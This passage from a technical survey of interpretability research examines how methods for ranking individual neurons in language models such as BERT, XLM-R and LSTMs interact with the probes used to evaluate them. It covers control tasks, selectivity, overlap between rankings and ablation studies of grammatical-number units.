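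They ran this on multilingual BERT and on XLM-R, a multilingual model based on RoBERTa, treating the 768 hidden-state coordinates of a single layer as the neurons. The experiment covered nine languages and thirteen attributes, including case, gender, tense, animacy and part of speech. Not every attribute was available in every language, which left 52 pairs of language and attribute. They tested each pair at layers 2, 7 and 12, giving 156 configurations per model.

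Compared with a random order, each probe was significantly more accurate with the best-ranked neurons first and significantly less accurate with the worst-ranked first. So all three ranking methods tend to put informative neurons near the top.

Comparisons between the probes were much less orderly. The configurations fell into three patterns, and an earlier version of the study, Antverg and Belinkov's *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, gives an example of each:

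- Almost half of the configurations went as one would hope. With either probe, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking. Definiteness in Bulgarian (layer 7) is an example.
- In other configurations, once $k$ was large enough, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked ones. This happened for part of speech in Hindi (layer 12).
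- In the rest, the linear probe did better with random or reversed neurons than the Gaussian probe did with its own top-ranked ones. This happened for animacy in Russian (layer 2), where the Gaussian probe eventually did worse than always guessing the most common label.

A random order contains no information about which neurons matter, so when random neurons beat top-ranked ones, the difference must come from the probe. Comparing each method's ranking through its own probe could therefore give a badly wrong answer in over half of the configurations.

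XLM-R gave very similar results, and most configurations showed the same pattern in both models. Antverg and Belinkov set their clustering algorithm to find three groups, so the number of patterns is partly a choice. But the reversals within individual configurations don't depend on the grouping.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe might do well with arbitrary neurons because it recognizes the word and recalls the label that the word had in training. For example, it could learn that "walk" is usually a verb without finding anything in the activations about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how easily a probe can do this:

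1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

In such a control task, "dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout the corpus and "quickly" as a preposition. Grammatical information doesn't help, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. For words missing from the training data, it can only guess.

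Hewitt and Liang compared several probes for English part-of-speech tagging on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The restricted linear probe first compresses the hidden vector into ten numbers, each a weighted sum of all the neurons. The four probes' accuracies are within 0.3 points of each other on the real tags but differ by almost 29 points on the control tags. Accuracy on the real task therefore indicates almost nothing about how much a probe could be memorizing.

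Selectivity also depends on the activations. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer use it as a shortcut.

A control task may not measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting-based probe that scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations contribute nothing when the labels are random. This explanation is consistent with the ELMo results, where the same linear probe scores 71.2% on the control tags using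 the first layer and 65.2% using the second.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal probe for that task only memorizes each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids control tasks by measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations. A probe then gets less credit if it needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

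Control tasks remain in use despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging, following the original method. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. This conclusion is too strong, because the usual control task tests for only one shortcut.

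The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore assigns random labels to positions instead of words, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes did better than the second control.

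### Is the Gaussian probe memorizing?

Antverg and Belinkov found that, once $k$ passed a certain point, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every configuration and with every ranking. They concluded that the Gaussian probe tends to memorize words, which could explain why it does so well even when the neuron ranking is reversed. Most of the part-of-speech configurations followed that pattern, and memorizing should help most with part of speech, since pronouns and determiners are short, fixed lists of words.

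The number of parameters supports the same conclusion. For each label, the Gaussian probe estimates $k$ means and $k(k+1)/2$ variances and covariances, while the linear probe has $k$ weights and a constant.

| Neurons | Linear, per label | Gaussian, per label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 65 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,325 |
| 150 | 151 | 11,475 |

With 10 neurons, the Gaussian probe has about six times as many parameters as the linear one, and with 150 it has 76 times as many. The difference in selectivity should therefore widen as neurons are added.

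But low selectivity shows only that a probe can memorize random tags, not that memorizing makes it accurate on real ones. Stańczak and colleagues instead attribute the Gaussian probe's good results on small subsets to its ability to draw curved boundaries between labels. For example, the neuron described earlier stays near 0 on present verbs and takes values near $-2$ or $+2$ on past verbs. A linear probe can't use it, but a Gaussian probe can do so without memorizing any words.

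Both explanations may be right, for different subset sizes. The Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear one with six of the seven rankings at 10 neurons, and with five of the seven at 50 and at 150. Its advantage was most noticeable with small subsets. It has few parameters to memorize with at those sizes, so curved boundaries seem the better explanation. Memorization is more plausible for large subsets.

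The argument from pronouns and determiners is also weaker than it looks, because Antverg and Belinkov dropped every label with fewer than 100 distinct words in any part of the data. This mostly removed function words, so in English it should already have excluded most closed classes. Scoring both probes only on words that never occur in the training data would be a more direct test. If the Gaussian probe's advantage came from memorizing, it should disappear.

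The Gaussian probe's failures have a clearer cause. In configurations such as Russian animacy, few or none of the informative neurons have roughly Gaussian activations, so the probe fits the wrong distribution to most or all of them, and its accuracy can fall as $k$ grows. The original Gaussian curves could not show such a fall because, for both accuracy and information, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reported the best value reached so far.

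Testing two probes on the same random subsets of neurons shows how much the probe matters when no ranking is involved. In the comparison by Stańczak and colleagues described earlier, the conditional Poisson probe gave a higher information estimate than the Gaussian probe in 50% of the experiments with 10 neurons, 70% with 100 and 99% with 250.

### Selectivity rises when the probe sees fewer neurons

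When Durrani and colleagues looked for the smallest sufficient sets of neurons, they also measured selectivity. In BERT, it rose in all four tasks when they retrained the linear probe on the selected neurons alone:

| Task | Neurons selected | Selectivity, all 9,984 neurons | Selectivity, selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 14.45 | 31.68 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 5.77 | 27.17 |
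| Chunking | 1,000 | 16.30 | 29.19 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 7.33 | 15.06 |

Selectivity also rose in every task in the other three models. Durrani and colleagues took this as evidence that the probes on selected neurons memorize less and that the selection works.

The evidence for less memorization is good. For part of speech in BERT, accuracy on the real tags barely changed, from 96.04% to 95.86%, while accuracy on the control tags fell from about 82% to 64%. This makes it harder to attribute the 400 neurons' high accuracy to the probe memorizing the vocabulary.

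The evidence that the selection works is much weaker, because a probe with fewer inputs can memorize less, whichever neurons it uses. With 44 tags, a linear probe has about 439,000 weights on all the neurons and 17,600 on 400 of them. Hewitt and Liang raised a linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 by restricting its rank, without selecting any neurons. The comparison doesn't include a probe on 400 random neurons, which would be needed to credit the ranking. If random neurons reached 90% on the real tags and 59% on the control tags, their selectivity would be 31, nearly the same as that of the selected neurons.

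Selectivity also doesn't keep rising as the set shrinks. With no neurons, a probe can only guess the most common tag. The control tags have about the same frequencies as the real ones, so the probe would score about the same on both tasks and its selectivity would be close to zero. For BERT, selectivity therefore rises from 14 with all neurons to 32 with 400, then falls back towards zero. The peak depends on how quickly accuracy falls on each task, and it doesn't mark the set with exactly the right neurons.

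### The better ranking depends on the subset size

Antverg and Belinkov found that, with few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with the ranking from its own weights, which one would expect to suit it best. As $k$ grew, the probe's own ranking overtook the Gaussian one. They saw this in examples of all three patterns. The mean-difference ranking gave decent accuracy but was usually behind the other two.

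The order of the original pairings also reverses as the number of neurons grows. The Gaussian probe with the Gaussian ranking was significantly better than the linear probe with the weight ranking at 10 and 50 neurons. At 150 neurons, the tests rejected the hypothesis that the Gaussian pairing was better. Two careful studies could therefore reach different conclusions about which method is best just because one stopped at 50 neurons and the other continued to 150.

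Antverg and Belinkov offer two explanations for why the Gaussian ranking falls behind. Greedy selection tries every neuron for the first pick, but it considers a smaller share of the possible sets with each later pick, so it becomes more likely to miss the best set. The ranking also tends to miss informative neurons whose activations aren't Gaussian.

Greedy selection can produce a crossover by itself. In the earlier example with neurons C, $B_1$ and $B_2$, greedy selection beat the weight ranking with one neuron and fell far behind it with two, even though all activations were exactly Gaussian.

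There is a similar crossover in the results of Gurnee and colleagues, although they used different models (seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and feed-forward units instead of hidden-state coordinates. Whatever the selection method, they trained a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons, so these F1 scores compare selections made in different ways with the same kind of probe:

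| Selection | 1 neuron | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.890 |
| Logistic-regression weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.906 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.902 |
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.755 |

The weight ranking again does relatively poorly for the smallest sets. It performs worse than the mean-difference ranking with one or two neurons and better from three onward. The differences are small, and the mean-difference ranking may have benefited because every method, including random selection, started from neurons with large mean differences.

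The choice of ranking affects claims about localization most when the claimed set of neurons is tiny. If a weight ranking needs 20 neurons to reach some accuracy, another ranking might need only five. A reasonable precaution is to run several rankings with the same probe and, for each $k$, use the one that does best on validation data. The resulting curve is still a lower limit on what the best $k$ neurons could achieve with that probe, but it depends less on any one ranking's weaknesses.

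### Does optimal selection remove the problem?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that their optimal sparse probing addresses the confusion between ranking and probe because it can prove that it has found the best small set of neurons. With an ordinary ranking, a poor score for five neurons may just mean that the ranking picked the wrong five, but a proof of optimality rules out that explanation.

But exact search finds the best set of neurons only for a linear classifier, and another classifier might work best with others. If the neuron with values near $-2$, 0 and $+2$ were the only one with information about tense, exact search would correctly find that no linear probe on one neuron can predict tense, even though a Gaussian probe could do it almost perfectly. In the made-up table at the start of this section, exact search finds the best possible column for the linear probe but doesn't show how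 different the other row would be.

The proof of optimality is also more limited than the name suggests, because the search chose among only 50 preselected neurons and often ran out of time. With six or more neurons, the simple weight ranking scored slightly higher on held-out data than the supposedly optimal sets.

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that very sparse probes are too simple to memorize, and this argument is stronger. A linear probe on eight neurons has nine parameters, far too few to store separate labels for thousands of words. A neuron could still respond to one particular word, which would be enough to identify a tag such as the one for "to", but the word's identity would then come from the model rather than from memorization by the probe.

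The random row in the table is more useful for judging a ranking than the proof of optimality. It uses the same kind of probe and the same number of neurons as the other rows, so the gap between them comes from how the neurons were selected. That gap is about 0.26 with one neuron and about 0.14 with eight. The random neurons had also passed the first filter for large mean differences, so a comparison with neurons drawn from the whole layer might show a larger gap.

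*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) applies the same kind of check to a property outside linguistics. It ranks individual dimensions of attention heads in two independent ways, builds separate classifiers from the rankings, and compares the best neuron with randomly chosen ones. In four of five models, the best neuron had an AUC of at least 0.969, while random neurons had 0.65 to 0.75. However, the two rankings put different neurons first in three of the five models.

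## Whether different rankings pick the same neurons

Two rankings can select entirely different neurons and still give a probe the same accuracy. This matters if the goal is to find which neurons encode a property such as tense, and not only how many a probe needs. Published overlaps between rankings range from almost none to nearly complete, partly because studies measure overlap differently.

### Measuring overlap

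The simplest measure is the number of neurons $m$ that two sets of size $k$ share, or the shared fraction $s = m/k$. Many papers instead report the intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity. It divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one of them. For sets of equal size,

$$J = \frac{m}{2k - m}, \qquad s = \frac{2J}{1 + J}.$$

Two sets of 100 neurons that share 50 have a shared fraction of 0.50 but an intersection over union of only 0.33.

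Some overlap arises by chance. If a layer has $N$ neurons, each has a probability of $k/N$ of being in a random set of size $k$, so $r$ random sets have on average $N(k/N)^r$ neurons in common. For sets of 100 neurons from BERT's 768, this average is 13.0 for two sets and 1.7 for three. Two random sets usually share between 7 and 19 neurons.

The chance level depends on the size of the sets. With 768 neurons in total, two random sets share on average 13% of their neurons when $k$ is 100, but 1.3% when $k$ is 10. The ratio of observed to expected overlap can therefore mislead. Blicharz and Grunwald's BERT study of AI-written text compared the neurons selected for different text generators and found an average overlap about 24 times the chance level. But the average intersection over union was 0.073, so two generators shared only about 14% of their neurons. The ratio is large because two random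 sets of around 55 neurons out of 9,216 share almost none. With 100 neurons out of 768, even identical sets share only 7.7 times as many neurons as random ones.

### Three rankings of one layer

Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons from their weight, Gaussian and mean-difference rankings. In all 156 configurations of language, attribute and layer, the three rankings shared more neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance. One such result would be weak evidence, since three random sets share two or more neurons about half the time. The same result in all 156 configurations is good evidence that some neurons rank high whatever the method.

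In most configurations, the weight and mean-difference rankings overlapped more than any other pair. Antverg and Belinkov find this reasonable, because both are meant to find neurons that separate the labels, while the Gaussian ranking selects neurons by a probe's performance. The Gaussian ranking is also greedy and skips neurons that nearly duplicate ones it has already picked, so it would differ from the mean-difference ranking even if both methods worked perfectly.

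### The same property in different languages

Overlap can also show whether a multilingual model encodes a property in the same neurons for different languages. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov found that the mean-difference rankings for number in Spanish and French share 70 of their top 100 neurons. The Gaussian ranking gave almost no overlap between languages, and the weight ranking gave less than the mean-difference ranking. So whether the model appears to use the same neurons for number in different languages depends on the ranking.

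Redundancy could explain much of this disagreement. If several neurons carry the same information about number, greedy selection may choose one of them in the Spanish data and another in the French data because of small differences between the samples. The mean-difference ranking would list them all in both languages.

The high overlap may also have a cause unrelated to grammar. A mean-difference ranking of raw activations favors neurons with large values, and the same few neurons may have large values in every language. This could explain why every pair of configurations in XLM-R, including pairs for different attributes, overlapped at least as much as expected by chance. It explains the multilingual BERT results less completely, because some pairs there overlapped less than expected by chance.

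In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study, covering 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. They used the probe described earlier, which is trained on random subsets of neurons, and greedily selected 50 neurons from the last layer of each model. No dictionary form appeared in more than one of the training, development and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing vocabulary. On average, two languages shared about 10 of their 50 neurons (20%) for a category, compared with the 3.3 expected by chance in a layer of 768.

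They then tested whether each overlap was larger than chance would produce. This table gives the percentage of language pairs that passed, for some of the categories:

| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
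| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

A pair of languages that failed the test may still share neurons. The study corrected for the number of comparisons, which makes the test stricter for categories with many language pairs. In a layer of 768 neurons, a single pair must share at least 7 neurons out of 50 for the overlap to be significant at the 5% level. With the 861 comparisons for part of speech, the first pair tested must share at least 12. The average overlap of 10 neurons would therefore be highly significant in a single comparison but would not meet this stricter threshold.

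The percentages for the two sizes of XLM-R are also hard to compare. Stańczak and colleagues found that languages tend to share fewer neurons in the larger model, yet for number and part of speech, more language pairs passed the test. The larger model has more neurons per layer (1,024), so random sets overlap less and a smaller overlap is enough to pass.

Languages from the same genus, such as the Baltic languages, tended to share more neurons, and categories with many possible values generally had less overlap. Overlap was also strongly correlated with the amount of text in a language that the model had seen in training. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that more data gives a language better representations that are more entangled with those of other languages. These overlaps would be easier to interpret if we knew how much two rankings for the same language overlap when they come from different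 sentences. If two such rankings for grammatical number in Spanish shared only 30% of their neurons, a 20% overlap between Spanish and French would be close to the most we could expect.

### Six rankings and two voting scores

Fan and colleagues made the broadest comparison of methods. They ranked the neurons in each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R by six methods: lasso weights, ridge weights, Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA), mean difference, the Gaussian probe, and the overlap between a label and a neuron's high activations. We call the last method "threshold ranking" here to avoid confusion, because it scores single neurons by intersection over union. The labels covered parts of speech, meaning and phrase structure, and each set contained the top 10, 30 or 50 neurons from a ranking.

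Fan and colleagues wanted a way to judge rankings without a probe. They treated the methods as voters and assumed that neurons chosen by several methods are more informative. Each ranking received two scores:

- *AvgOverlap* is its average intersection over union with the other rankings.
- *NeuronVote* first combines the other rankings into one list, giving a neuron more points the higher each method places it. The score is the intersection over union with the top of that list.

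For parts of speech in BERT, averaged over layers 1, 6 and 12, the scores were:

| Ranking | NeuronVote | AvgOverlap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.532 | 0.269 |
| LCA | 0.514 | 0.258 |
| Lasso | 0.473 | 0.240 |
| Threshold | 0.365 | 0.156 |
| Ridge | 0.362 | 0.177 |
| Gaussian | 0.169 | 0.086 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The abstract reports that ranking methods share over 60% of their neurons, but the average overlap is at most 0.27. Part of the difference comes from the units. The average overlap is an intersection over union, and a value of 0.269 corresponds to a shared fraction of about 42%, while the 60% figure is probably a shared fraction. In layer 1 of BERT, the mean-difference ranking overlapped 66% with LCA and 55% with the lasso, and its AvgOverlap was 0.262. If the two percentages are shared fractions, the other three methods have an average intersection over union of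 about 0.15, which fits the moderate overlaps that Fan and colleagues describe. If they were intersections over union, that average would be about 0.03, barely above chance.

The rest of the difference comes from averaging over unequal pairs. Fan and colleagues also calculated NeuronVote with a single voter, which makes it the overlap between two methods. Converted into approximate shared fractions, those scores are:

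| | LCA | Lasso | Ridge | Threshold | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 69% | 62% | 43% | 43% | 20% |
| LCA | | 68% | 39% | 36% | 18% |
| Lasso | | | 38% | 33% | 17% |
| Ridge | | | | 28% | – |
| Threshold | | | | | 16% |

Of the fifteen pairs of ranking methods, only the three formed from mean difference, LCA and lasso overlap by more than 60%. The other reported pairs overlap by 16% to 43%, so the "over 60%" figure does not hold for ranking methods in general.

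Average overlaps were higher in the other models, up to 0.47 in RoBERTa and 0.44 in XLM-R, but the XLM-R figures may be unreliable. Four of its six AvgOverlap scores for the last layer match BERT's to three decimals, which looks like a copying error. The Gaussian ranking also has an average overlap of about 0.18 with the other methods in most XLM-R layers, but only 0.03 to 0.05 with the list that combines them.

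Agreement also depends on the layer. In BERT, LCA's NeuronVote score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, and the lasso's score fell almost as much, while the mean-difference ranking's score fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the last layer to its highly correlated neurons. This explanation fits the lasso's drop, since the L1 penalty chooses almost arbitrarily among correlated neurons.

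### Does agreement mean that a ranking is right?

Votes from several methods are good evidence when the methods make independent mistakes, but these methods don't. LCA is the lasso with an added L2 penalty, which largely explains the 68% overlap between the two. Strong penalties like the ones Fan and colleagues used can also make a weight ranking resemble the mean difference ranking, even though mean difference seems more independent.

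Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby", so they recalculated the scores with different groups of voters. With only the Gaussian, ridge and threshold rankings as voters, mean difference still scored higher than LCA, at 0.265 to 0.229. LCA scored higher in only three combinations, all of which included the lasso. The mean-difference ranking's lead therefore doesn't come only from the two lasso-like methods.

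*MeanSelect*, a new method proposed as a case study, shows how a lobby of similar rankings can raise a method's score. It divides a neuron's mean difference by the range of its activations on the label. In every layer of BERT except the last, its AvgOverlap was higher than that of any of the original six methods. In layer 6, for example, it scored 0.374, compared with 0.303 for mean difference. This is probably because MeanSelect's score includes its overlap with the mean-difference ranking, the one most similar to it, while the mean-difference ranking's score doesn't include overlap with itself. NeuronVote did not give MeanSelect the same advantage.

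Methods can also agree because they share a bias. Mean differences and penalized weights both favor neurons with large raw activations, so several rankings could put the same high-activation neuron near the top even if a neuron with smaller activations predicted the label better.

Disagreement between methods doesn't reliably indicate error either. In the earlier vector with a hundred copies of one tense neuron, suppose that two methods each choose ten copies at random. They share one neuron on average, or 10%, although both sets predict tense as well as the whole vector does. Both methods would get lower voting scores, even though it makes no difference which copies they chose. This may have happened to Ridge, which had mediocre voting scores although its neurons gave the most accurate probes in Fan and colleagues' own test.

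Rankings can also disagree harmlessly because they treat the sign of a neuron's response differently. The threshold ranking selects only neurons with high activations on a label, while weight rankings also select neurons with strongly negative ones. If both kinds were equally common, the threshold ranking could share only about half of its neurons with a ranking that ignores sign, so its 43% overlap with mean difference would be close to the maximum. The same reasoning suggests that Fan and colleagues used absolute values in their mean-difference ranking, although their formula omits them, because a signed ranking would be unlikely to share 69% of its neurons with LCA.

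A neuron that many methods select is a sensible place to start. But the voting scores measure how closely a ranking agrees with the others, so a ranking can score well and still be wrong.

### The same ranking on new examples

Comparing two methods requires knowing how consistent each one's own results are. Two studies from 2026 give relevant figures, though neither concerns a grammatical property.

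Blicharz and Grunwald repeatedly sampled AI-written and human texts and used the lasso to select neurons from BERT for each sample. The table gives the range of average overlaps across six text generators at their chosen penalty. The last column is an estimate of how many texts two samples share, given a pool of about 10,000 texts per generator.

| Texts per sample | Intersection over union | Texts in common |
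|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14–0.50 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0.46–0.62 | 20% |
| 3,500 | 0.53–0.68 | 35% |
| 5,000 | 0.58–0.68 | 50% |
| 7,500 | 0.68–0.75 | 75% |

With 7,500 texts, two selections share roughly 81% to 86% of their neurons. More data makes the selection more stable, but part of the improvement in the table comes from the larger samples sharing most of their texts. Selections from two separate samples of 7,500 would probably share fewer neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald also chose the penalty and sample size partly because those settings gave stable selections.

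Stability also depends on how many neurons are selected. With 7,500 texts, the strongest penalty selected 13 to 22 neurons, and the overlaps were 0.81 to 0.93. The weakest penalty selected 283 to 642 neurons, and the overlaps were 0.44 to 0.54. A short list of top neurons may therefore be reproducible even when the ranking below it is mostly noise.

Against this background, the overlap between the lasso and a ranking by each neuron's AUC looks very low, at 0.05 to 0.19. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the two methods select largely different neurons. But the sets differ greatly in size, which limits the intersection over union. For GPT-4, the lasso selected 74 neurons and the AUC rule 491, so the score could not have exceeded 74/491, or 0.15. The actual 0.127 implies that about 64 of the lasso's 74 neurons were also in the AUC set:

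| Generator | Lasso neurons | AUC neurons | Intersection over union | Neurons in both (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.127 | 64 |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.054 | 43 |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 0.139 | 45 |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.148 | 38 |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.185 | 17 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.096 | 15 |

For the first four generators, the lasso mostly chose a subset of the AUC neurons, as expected if it was discarding near-duplicates. The methods disagree much more for GPT-2, where the two sets are almost the same size but share only 15 neurons. Yet MPT has the lowest intersection over union in the table. The formula for converting this measure into a shared fraction doesn't apply to sets of such different sizes, so studies that report intersection over union should also report how many neurons each method selected.

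Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, ranked neurons in current models, including Qwen3-4B, by how consistently each contributes to the output of its attention or feed-forward block on code or mathematics. The top 1% of neurons hardly changed (intersection over union of at least 0.98) when they varied the settings of their statistical model. This shows that the settings matter little when there is plenty of data, but it doesn't test whether new programming problems would produce the same neurons. When they varied the number of examples used to score neurons, they measured how selectively the chosen neurons affected the model's coding ability, not how much the sets overlapped. The results were erratic with small samples and best with all 378 problems.

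They did measure overlap between domains, by comparing the top 1% of neurons for code, mathematics and general text. The number of neurons common to all three sets, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.264 for attention and 0.085 for feed-forward neurons. The paper takes the first figure to mean that about 26% of the selected attention neurons are shared. For three sets of equal size, however, 0.264 means that between 35% and 52% of each set is common to all three, and the range for feed-forward neurons is 12% to 22%. Many of the neurons that rank highest for code therefore also rank highest for ordinary text, so a high rank for one kind of input does not make a neuron specific to it.

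## Whether the model uses the neurons that are picked

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so researchers have to intervene on neurons to find out which ones affect the output. The answer depends on how they change the neurons, how much they change them, and which sentences they test.

### How a neuron can carry tense without affecting the verb

In most language models, the final score of each possible next word is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden vector. The model's preference for "walks" over "walked" is therefore

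$$s_{\text{walks}} - s_{\text{walked}} = \sum_j (u_{\text{walks},j} - u_{\text{walked},j})\, h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $u_{w,j}$ is its weight for word $w$. Suppose two neurons are both at $+1$ when the next verb should be in the present tense and at $-1$ when it should be in the past. Neuron 1 has a weight of 0.5 for both words. Neuron 2 has a weight of 0.5 for "walks" and $-0.5$ for "walked". A probe can predict tense equally well from either. But neuron 1 raises or lowers both scores together and has no effect on the choice, while neuron 2 shifts the preference by 1 towards the correct form. At earlier layers, later weights can cancel a signal in the same way.

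A neuron can easily carry information that the model doesn't use. For example, the activation of a neuron that responds to "yesterday" predicts the past tense, even if the model uses that neuron only to predict other time expressions. A neuron with random incoming weights would also carry some information about tense, because it combines inputs that do.

### Zeroing neurons in the probe and in the model

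Several experiments described earlier set neurons to zero in the probe's input. By then the model has finished running, so the experiment cannot change its output and only measures how much the probe relied on those neurons. Zeroing a neuron inside the model, by contrast, makes all later layers run without its normal value.

Dalvi and colleagues ran both kinds of test. For the second, they also ranked neurons without linguistic labels. They trained three copies of each model on different data and ranked a neuron highly if its activations correlated strongly with those of some neuron in another copy. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the translation encoder, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Zeroing the top neurons also harmed next-word prediction in the language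 models much more than zeroing the bottom ones.

They then zeroed neurons in the English–French system in the order given by their probes for parts of speech and for semantic tags. This hurt translation less than zeroing the top cross-model neurons did, but more than zeroing the bottom ones. The neurons that best predict a part of speech are therefore not the ones that matter most for translation.

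It is harder to say whether the system uses these neurons for parts of speech. BLEU falls after any kind of mistake, so a drop shows only that the neurons affect translation in some way. The comparison also doesn't include randomly chosen neurons. Removing the neurons at the bottom of the cross-model ranking does unusually little harm, and removing random ones might have done as much damage as removing those the probe ranked highest.

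### Two units for long-distance agreement

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ran a more specific test in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studying whether a recurrent network gives a verb the same number as its subject. The network is an LSTM, which carries information from word to word in memory cells, and has two layers of 650 units. They gave it the start of a sentence and checked whether it preferred "greets" or "greet". Then they zeroed each of the 1,300 units in turn.

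Units 776 and 988 stood out. Zeroing unit 776 lowered agreement accuracy only with plural subjects, and zeroing unit 988 lowered it only with singular ones. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Start of sentence | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100 | – | – |
| the boys | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82 |
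| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Removing one unit reduces accuracy to about chance when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, but removing any single unit makes little difference when the verb directly follows the subject.

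Lakretz and colleagues explain how the two units keep the number of the subject. An LSTM unit updates its memory by

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t,$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is new information, $i_t$ controls how much of it enters and $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays. At its kind of subject, a number unit has a high $i_t$ and stores the number. Afterwards $i_t$ falls and $f_t$ stays close to 1, so "cars" in "the boy near the cars" does not overwrite the memory. The units' outgoing weights to singular and plural verb forms have opposite signs, so the stored number directly affects the choice of verb.

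The rest of the network also encodes grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues removed the two units, trained a linear classifier on the remaining activity at the subject, and tested it on later words. The classifier worked well for a few words, but at the second noun its AUC fell to about zero, meaning its predictions were consistently wrong. The second noun in these sentences always had the opposite number from the subject, so the remaining units had switched to encoding the number of the latest noun. Ten of these short-range units had outgoing weights that separated singular from plural verbs.

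Within the same network, number is therefore localized in two units when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, and distributed when the verb comes soon after the subject. A probe trained only on activations at the subject could miss this difference, because both kinds of unit encode the subject's number at that point.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units by how much damage each did when zeroed alone, then zeroed the top $k$ together. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, accuracy fell to chance in every network with fewer than four units zeroed, and with two on average. Zeroing more units brought accuracy below chance because the networks then defaulted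 to the singular. For gender agreement between nouns and adjectives, zeroing three units brought accuracy close to chance.

Lakretz and colleagues also used the small number of long-range units to predict where the network would fail. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to store the grammatical number of "boy" and "farmer" at the same time. They predicted that it would fail on the inner verb, "watches", because the long-range units would already hold the number of "boy". On sentences of this type, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb, while people stayed above chance.

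Transformers show some of the same patterns. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies separate feed-forward neurons for plural and singular verb forms in Pythia-1b. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the smaller Pythia-70M, using features that are learned combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. It finds that plural features steer the verb more effectively than singular ones, which suggests that singular is the default there too.

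### Shifting neurons instead of zeroing them

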